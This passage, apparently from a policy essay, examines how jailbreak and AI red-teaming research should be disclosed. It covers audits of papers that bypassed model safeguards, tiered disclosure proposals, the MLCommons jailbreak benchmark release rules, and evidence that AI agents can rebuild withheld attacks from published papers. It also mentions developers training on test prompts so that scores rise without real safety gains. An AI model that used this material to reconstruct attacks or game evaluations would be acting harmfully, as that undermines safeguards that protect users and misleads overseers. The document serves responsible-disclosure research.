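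Half of the papers released something an attacker could use, with 39% publishing code and another 11% including offensive prompts without the full code. Only 7% said they were withholding code for security reasons or restricting access to it. The remaining 43% didn't discuss availability, so readers can't tell whether their authors were being careful or just hadn't got round to releasing anything.

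Happe and Cito's finding most relevant to behavioural levers is that in nine of the papers (17%), researchers deliberately got around a model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. Some may have told the developer without reporting it, since Happe and Cito examined only the papers themselves. In three papers, researchers did contact developers about dangerous abilities they had noticed.

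Happe and Cito conclude that researchers have come to treat bypassing safeguards as a routine by-product of their work. Conferences could address this by stating that a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, even if an author uses it only as a tool. Developers would then receive more reports, though many would probably be about methods they already knew.

These papers come from a neighbouring field rather than from research on behavioural levers. Their authors wanted an agent that could hack, and used the jailbreak to get one. When the jailbreak is itself the finding, authors have more reason to report it, as AISI and Collu and colleagues did. Nobody has done a similar audit of papers on personas, many-shot prompts or steering vectors, so the 17% and the complete lack of reporting may not apply to them.

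Most of the audited papers also predate the 2026 rules, so they can't show whether the rules work. Only 37% had the separate ethics section that USENIX Security and IEEE S&P later required, and authors weighed the harms and benefits and explicitly stated their decision in just 7%. Happe and Cito expect the new rules to produce better statements but not necessarily safer releases, because an author can meet most of the requirements by describing a danger. Their criticism doesn't apply to the duty to report vulnerabilities before submission, which a description alone can't meet. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and advice for defenders.

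### A proposal to limit what secret evidence can support

When authors withhold prompts, readers have to take their results on trust. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that such papers should claim less. They focus mainly on papers that claim a powerful model is safe enough, for example because it falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. They complain that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. For instance, a company may report that its model refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts but keep the attempts secret.

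They propose three levels of disclosure. Suppose a company tests a new classifier on 500 secret jailbreaks and wants to publish a paper saying that it protects against biological misuse:

- **Public.** The company releases the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version it tested. Anyone can repeat the test, and the paper can make its claim in full.
- **Controlled.** The company shows the material to a confidential panel or approved independent auditors, and publishes a summary with its reasons for secrecy. The paper can still make a strong claim, but has to include the reviewers' qualifications.
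- **Restricted.** The company lets nobody outside see the material. It can mention the test as background, but can't use it to conclude that the classifier is good enough for release.

In the first year, authors would only list their safety claims, say what they had tested and choose a level for each claim. In the second, NeurIPS would test a panel of five to seven independent experts on at most five papers per conference. In the third, papers would carry visible labels, and authors who misused the system would face penalties up to rejection without full review. The pilot is small because Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that each confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours of the panel's time.

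The first year's changes would take little effort and be useful even if the panel never met. Authors could protect dangerous prompts without presenting untested conclusions as established. NeurIPS is a sensible place to start because other conferences have copied it before. ICML, ICLR and ACL later adopted the reproducibility checklist it introduced in 2019.

The proposal would be less useful for papers about ways to change a model's behaviour. Someone who publishes a jailbreak usually argues that a model is unsafe, and Vishwarupe and colleagues mainly want to limit other kinds of claim. Their rules would still apply if the paper tested whether a frontier model could help with a biological weapon or carry out cyberattacks by itself. NeurIPS would have to extend them to cover other jailbreak papers, which would be fair because an author can exaggerate an attack as easily as a company can exaggerate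 a defence. AISI's paper would meet the controlled standard in spirit, since Anthropic and OpenAI had reproduced its attack, but an author who withheld everything could not expect readers to accept a precise success rate.

In response to the objection that AI companies could publish elsewhere, Vishwarupe and colleagues say that companies submit their most significant work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks. That legitimacy may matter for new training methods, but it seems to matter less for urgent safety claims. In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 and then lifted the restrictions without waiting for conference review.

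### The problem of preprints

All these rules are weaker if the paper is already public, and NeurIPS, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P all let authors post a preprint before or during review. NeurIPS allows this so that authors can establish the date of their discovery and share it quickly. However, if a preprint contains a working jailbreak, an ethics reviewer who objects two months later can keep the paper out of the conference but can't make the prompt secret again. Collu and colleagues posted their preprint more than two years before they presented the paper.

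IEEE S&P lets authors post a preprint on the day they submit but doesn't require them to tell the developer until the rebuttal deadline, so they could meet the deadline and still inform the public first. The ethics committee might object, since the conference expects authors to avoid needless harm to users, but the harm could already have happened. USENIX Security's rule is better because authors normally have to tell the developer before they submit, but it doesn't help if they post a preprint before telling the developer.

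This objection is much stronger against rules meant to keep information secret than against rules that reward authors for telling the developer early. Researchers who hope to publish at USENIX Security know that reviewers will ask when the developer found out, so they have a reason to send the report before posting anything. But conference rules can't influence a hobbyist who doesn't plan to submit a paper.

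The objection doesn't defeat the proposal to narrow safety claims either. A company can say whatever it likes in a preprint, but it couldn't add a NeurIPS label showing that independent experts had checked the evidence. The label would help readers only if they were more sceptical of unlabelled papers, though, and journalists and officials often rely on preprints.

Happe and Cito's audit offers a little evidence on how authors behave without a conference's supervision. It drew 19 papers from a search for preprints and 35 from an index of published work. The preprints discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as the published papers, but they also released code or prompts more often (68% compared with 40%). With so few papers, either difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, authors who skip peer review are at least as aware of the danger but more willing to release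 the material.

Conferences could reduce the problem without banning preprints. They could ask authors when they told the developer and when they first made the work public, and require a good reason if they made it public first. Authors would also find it easier to wait if they didn't fear losing credit to a rival. NeurIPS already offers some protection, because in 2026 it generally didn't reject a paper for resembling work that appeared online after 1 March.

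## Partial publication and controlled access

Conferences let authors withhold a working attack if they explain why, but largely leave authors to decide what to withhold and who may see it. An author can publish the finding without the prompts, delay releasing the code, or share the sensitive parts only with vetted people. Many combine these options, as AISI did when it withheld its code but helped the affected companies reproduce its attack.

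### Leaving out the prompts

Leaving out the prompts mainly stops people who could copy a jailbreak but couldn't write one. It also makes the result harder to check, because a success rate means little without the prompts and replies behind it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports that attacks rebuilt from published papers sometimes didn't reach the success rates in those papers. Some of the attacks were old, and newer models may resist them better. Researchers also define success differently. Some count any reply that isn't an outright refusal, while others count only replies that fulfil the harmful request. Readers need the replies themselves to recount them under a stricter rule.

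Withholding the prompts achieves little if the rest of the paper lets a reader write new ones, as with many-shot jailbreaking. The same may be true of a method that uses a persona to change a model's behaviour, if the paper explains which kind of character works and why.

### Delaying the code

Delaying publication protects a hosted model while its developer repairs it, and other scientists only have to wait. But someone else may release the same work first, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019.

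OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full version, and two other teams had explicitly adopted staged releases. But by the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, other groups had released larger models.

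OpenAI used the nine months to study the risk with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next size down scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

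OpenAI had concluded in August that staged release and sharing models with partners would probably become a foundation of responsible publication. The results do not support so strong a conclusion, because the delay may have prevented misuse or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also conceded that determined people could build their own model. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also staged the release of a model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one.

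The Cornell and Middlebury studies are the part most worth copying. A researcher who holds back the code for a jailbreak could meanwhile test how much the code would help someone who had only read the paper.

### Sharing the rest with vetted people

Controlled access lets outsiders check a result without making the material public. The most developed precedent comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests. In 2023, a team that included Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, found that AI tools could redesign toxins such as ricin so that the software missed them. *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), published by the chemical engineering society AIChE, reports that screening software from four developers failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences. After repairs, each version missed only a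 few percent.

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team worked on the repairs in confidence for ten months. It published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) in *Science* only after screening companies had widely adopted the repairs. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard. Anyone who wants the withheld material applies to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, giving their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

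The team also planned for the long term, which authors who offer material on request may not do. Its plan allowed the material to be declassified once the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. A graduate student offering a new persona prompt on request has no such funding, and may not be able to answer requests for long after leaving the university.

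This arrangement suits a finding that stays dangerous for years. Jailbreaks are more numerous and go out of date faster, so the developer may replace the model while a scientist waits months for approval. Checks on affiliation also favour people at well-known institutions, although independent researchers find jailbreaks too.

The team restricted the protein sequences without knowing how dangerous they were. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, a later study, notes that the flaw's severity remained unclear because nobody had tested the designs in a laboratory. Decisions about jailbreaks can involve the same guesswork, since testers don't always check whether a model's dangerous answers are correct.

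The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to a tool's level of risk and verifying its users. It adds that managed access allows oversight of how they use the tool. Oversight is easiest when the tool stays on its owner's server. A jailbreak prompt is only text, and nobody can watch what a recipient does with a copy. A researcher could keep more control by running outsiders' tests for them, or by letting them run the prompts on a secure server that never displays the wording.

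### The MLCommons release rules

The most detailed recent example of partial publication is the jailbreak benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in October 2026. Its testers sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten using known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For each kind of material, MLCommons decided separately what to publish:

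| Material | Public | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories, and how well each worked on average | Names of the techniques, rewritten prompts, code |
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its change under attack; each type of harm averaged across models | Each model's results for a particular type of harm or attack |
| Automated judge | Scoring rules and error rates | The AI models it uses, their instructions and thresholds |

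MLCommons treated every release as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. It judged each item by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical harm. For each type of harm, it asked how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the content had a lawful use. It also asked how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether they lacked information or physical materials. A jailbreak adds little if an attacker already has the information and can't get the materials.

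Because of these questions, MLCommons has different plans for two of the most serious categories. Weapons of mass harm could cause a catastrophe that is difficult to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back. They could use a list of the models that help most readily to decide where to look for that knowledge. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish anything on weapons more detailed than averages across all the models.

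MLCommons expects to publish each model's results for material that sexually exploits children in future, even though such material has no lawful use, because child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to this abuse. The experts could name people who would use the results to protect someone, which is a better test for publication than how shocking the subject is. A government might also have a use for each model's weapons results, but MLCommons could share those privately.

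One member organisation argued that results this sensitive should come with margins of error, and MLCommons made this a condition for publishing any model's results by type of harm. It can't yet meet this condition because its automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, and the benchmark used only 24 original requests for each type of harm. MLCommons withheld these results for every type of harm, including the less dangerous ones, because they were too uncertain.

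MLCommons also keeps its prompts secret because developers can train on them. A model that has learned to refuse the exact test prompts will score better without being any safer, and if the judge is public, a developer can tune replies to satisfy it. Gray Swan withholds its test questions for a similar reason. This argument applies even when the questions are harmless, but only until the testers retire the test.

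The two reasons for secrecy conflict over what to tell developers. To prevent misuse, the developer should get the exact prompts so that it can repair the model, but a benchmark only works if those prompts are kept from the developer in particular. MLCommons resolves this by telling developers about the general weakness and withholding the test items. Developers then have less to train against, but the loss is modest because MLCommons took all its attacks from existing work. The test items are also only partly secret, since the 264 original requests came from a public practice set. MLCommons plans to use a private set in later versions.

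MLCommons keeps the full evidence, including prompts, replies and human ratings, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers to inspect under controlled conditions. So far a member organisation has reviewed the code for the attacks, which is better than no check but less independent than a review by a critic. MLCommons also suggests that researchers could deposit timestamped copies of their work. This would let them prove who found a jailbreak first without publishing it, removing one motive for rushing out a preprint.

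Keeping the names of the techniques secret stops outsiders from finding some mistakes in the benchmark. One technique used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write its prompts, and MLCommons then tested almost the same model, which may have made that model look weaker than it is. MLCommons discovered the overlap after the tests, reported it and calculated that it wouldn't change the model's grade. Without the names, an outside reader could not have found the overlap or repeated the calculation.

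### Whether withheld details stay hidden

Withholding a prompt fails if someone else discovers it, someone with access leaks it, or a reader works it out from what is public. AI has made it easier to discover or work out what was withheld, though most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary software.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, argues that secrecy has lost much of its value because attackers can ask their own AI model to find a flaw instead of reading about it. That assumes their model will find the same flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test by the security company Echo in which three leading models searched the same code in the same way. They found 121 distinct potential flaws. Only one turned up in all three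 searches, and 100 turned up in just one. Attackers who use the same model as the researcher may overlap more, but the test suggests that a particular flaw can stay hidden even when everyone is looking for flaws.

A small hint may be enough to change this. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, posted a fix for a flaw in software used by web servers. Willison (2026) notes that someone was testing Madhavapeddy's website for the flaw within about ten minutes. Madhavapeddy (2026) also reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that his AI agents could find a way to exploit the flaw knowing only roughly what it concerned. Schneier (2026) repeated the warning in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that a "mere rumor" of a flaw is now enough.

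Echo's test and Madhavapeddy's experience are compatible, because AI models seem to search in different places until a hint sends them all to the same one. If the same is true of jailbreaks, announcing that a weakness exists helps attackers more than it used to, and a paper that explains the mechanism helps them even more. But Madhavapeddy's account is a single case, and his agents could read the program's source code. Someone attacking a hosted model has to send each guess to the developer to test it, which takes money and may get their account closed. Nothing similar slows down someone who has downloaded an open-weight model.

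*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) provides more direct evidence, reporting that AI agents turned published jailbreak papers into working attacks and reproduced the original results almost perfectly. Withholding code therefore protects very little if the paper explains everything the code does. AISI left out more than code, and its omissions gave better protection in its test with engineers. An omission protects more when the missing part took months of work to discover than when it follows from the description.

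Neither team tested how much of an attack a current AI agent could rebuild from a deliberately redacted paper. An author could run that test before publishing, probably with less effort than recruiting engineers. If the agent rebuilds the attack, the author should remove more detail or accept that releasing the paper amounts to full publication. If the agent fails, the result will hold only until better agents appear.

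Removing more from a paper can make what remains less useful. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well AI models could redact 514 documents under rules about what had to stay secret. More advanced models removed sensitive information more securely, but keeping the rest of the text useful remained difficult. The documents came from individuals, companies and governments, so the results may not apply exactly to jailbreak papers. But redacting those papers involves the same difficulty, because the explanation that helps a defender can also help an attacker.

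Evidence about leaks is thinner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Project Zero also found that sharing software flaws under embargo led to leaks. Nobody has published comparable figures for withheld jailbreaks. A recipient who forwards a prompt may leave no trace, so the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. Giving the material to fewer people is the simplest precaution, but then fewer people can check the work.

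### Who should decide

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold. It begins with a "disclosure ladder" of four levels:

- **L0, public.** The researchers release the code, the results and any data they legally can.
- **L1, public with redactions.** They remove dangerous prompts, weights or attack details and record why.
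- **L2, controlled access.** They share the sensitive material with vetted outsiders.
- **L3, delayed release.** They announce now that the material exists and why they are withholding it, and release it once the risk falls or defences exist.

The levels are useful labels, but they aren't strictly ordered from most open to most secret. Material at L3 is supposed to become public eventually, while material at L2 may never be released. A researcher could also use several levels at once, for instance by redacting a paper, showing the prompts to two outsiders and releasing the code in a year.

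Navaie worries that an exception for hazardous information could become a cover for "selective opacity". A company might publish the tests its model passed and call the ones it failed too dangerous to release. Under his procedure, a committee has to approve each restriction. Its members are the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and at least one outside expert. They sign a form that covers five points:

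1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How likely that is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. Which level of the ladder applies.
5. When, or under what condition, someone will reconsider the decision.

Leaving any of these off the form is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log lists the kind of material the researchers withheld, the date for reconsidering the restriction and the names of the committee members. Anyone can challenge the decision, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new members.

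The log and the review date would address much of the complaint against company NDAs, which never expire. But the committee reviews only decisions to withhold, so a researcher can post a working jailbreak in full without review. The procedure therefore limits excessive secrecy without addressing the unilateralist's curse, under which the most optimistic team publishes. Requiring the same review before anyone releases a universal jailbreak for a leading model would fix this. The lead researcher has the most to gain from the decision, and so should probably give evidence to the committee rather than sit on it.

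Navaie acknowledges that the procedure takes staff time and that a laboratory adopting it alone could fall behind its competitors. He calls the wider set of rules a well-specified proposal, "not a validated intervention". He has tested only one part, a scoring guide for research papers, which he applied to eight well-known papers. Nobody has yet shown that the committee would make better decisions than authors do.

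A committee is one of several possible judges. Authors understand the finding best and can act immediately, but they also want to publish. An employer can stop its staff from publishing, but a company may do so to protect its reputation. A university ethics board may find nothing to review if the study involves no human subjects. An outside clearing house, such as the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, could compare findings from many teams and look after the material when the authors move on, provided it can protect the material from theft.

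In the protein case, several parties helped decide what to release and to whom. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council read the paper at a workshop and told the team they probably shouldn't distribute it. The team then consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Microsoft says those consulted disagreed, with some urging full transparency so that others could reproduce the research and build on it. The team designed the tiers, the editors of *Science* accepted them, and the committee at IBBIS decides who gets access.

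This took two years from start to publication, which would be far too slow for most methods of changing a model's behaviour. A researcher whose persona prompt makes a chatbot rude can decide alone what to publish. But if a jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, an outsider with no stake in the paper or the model should approve what becomes public. Someone other than the author should control access to the rest, because an author who screens requests can turn away the people most likely to find a mistake.
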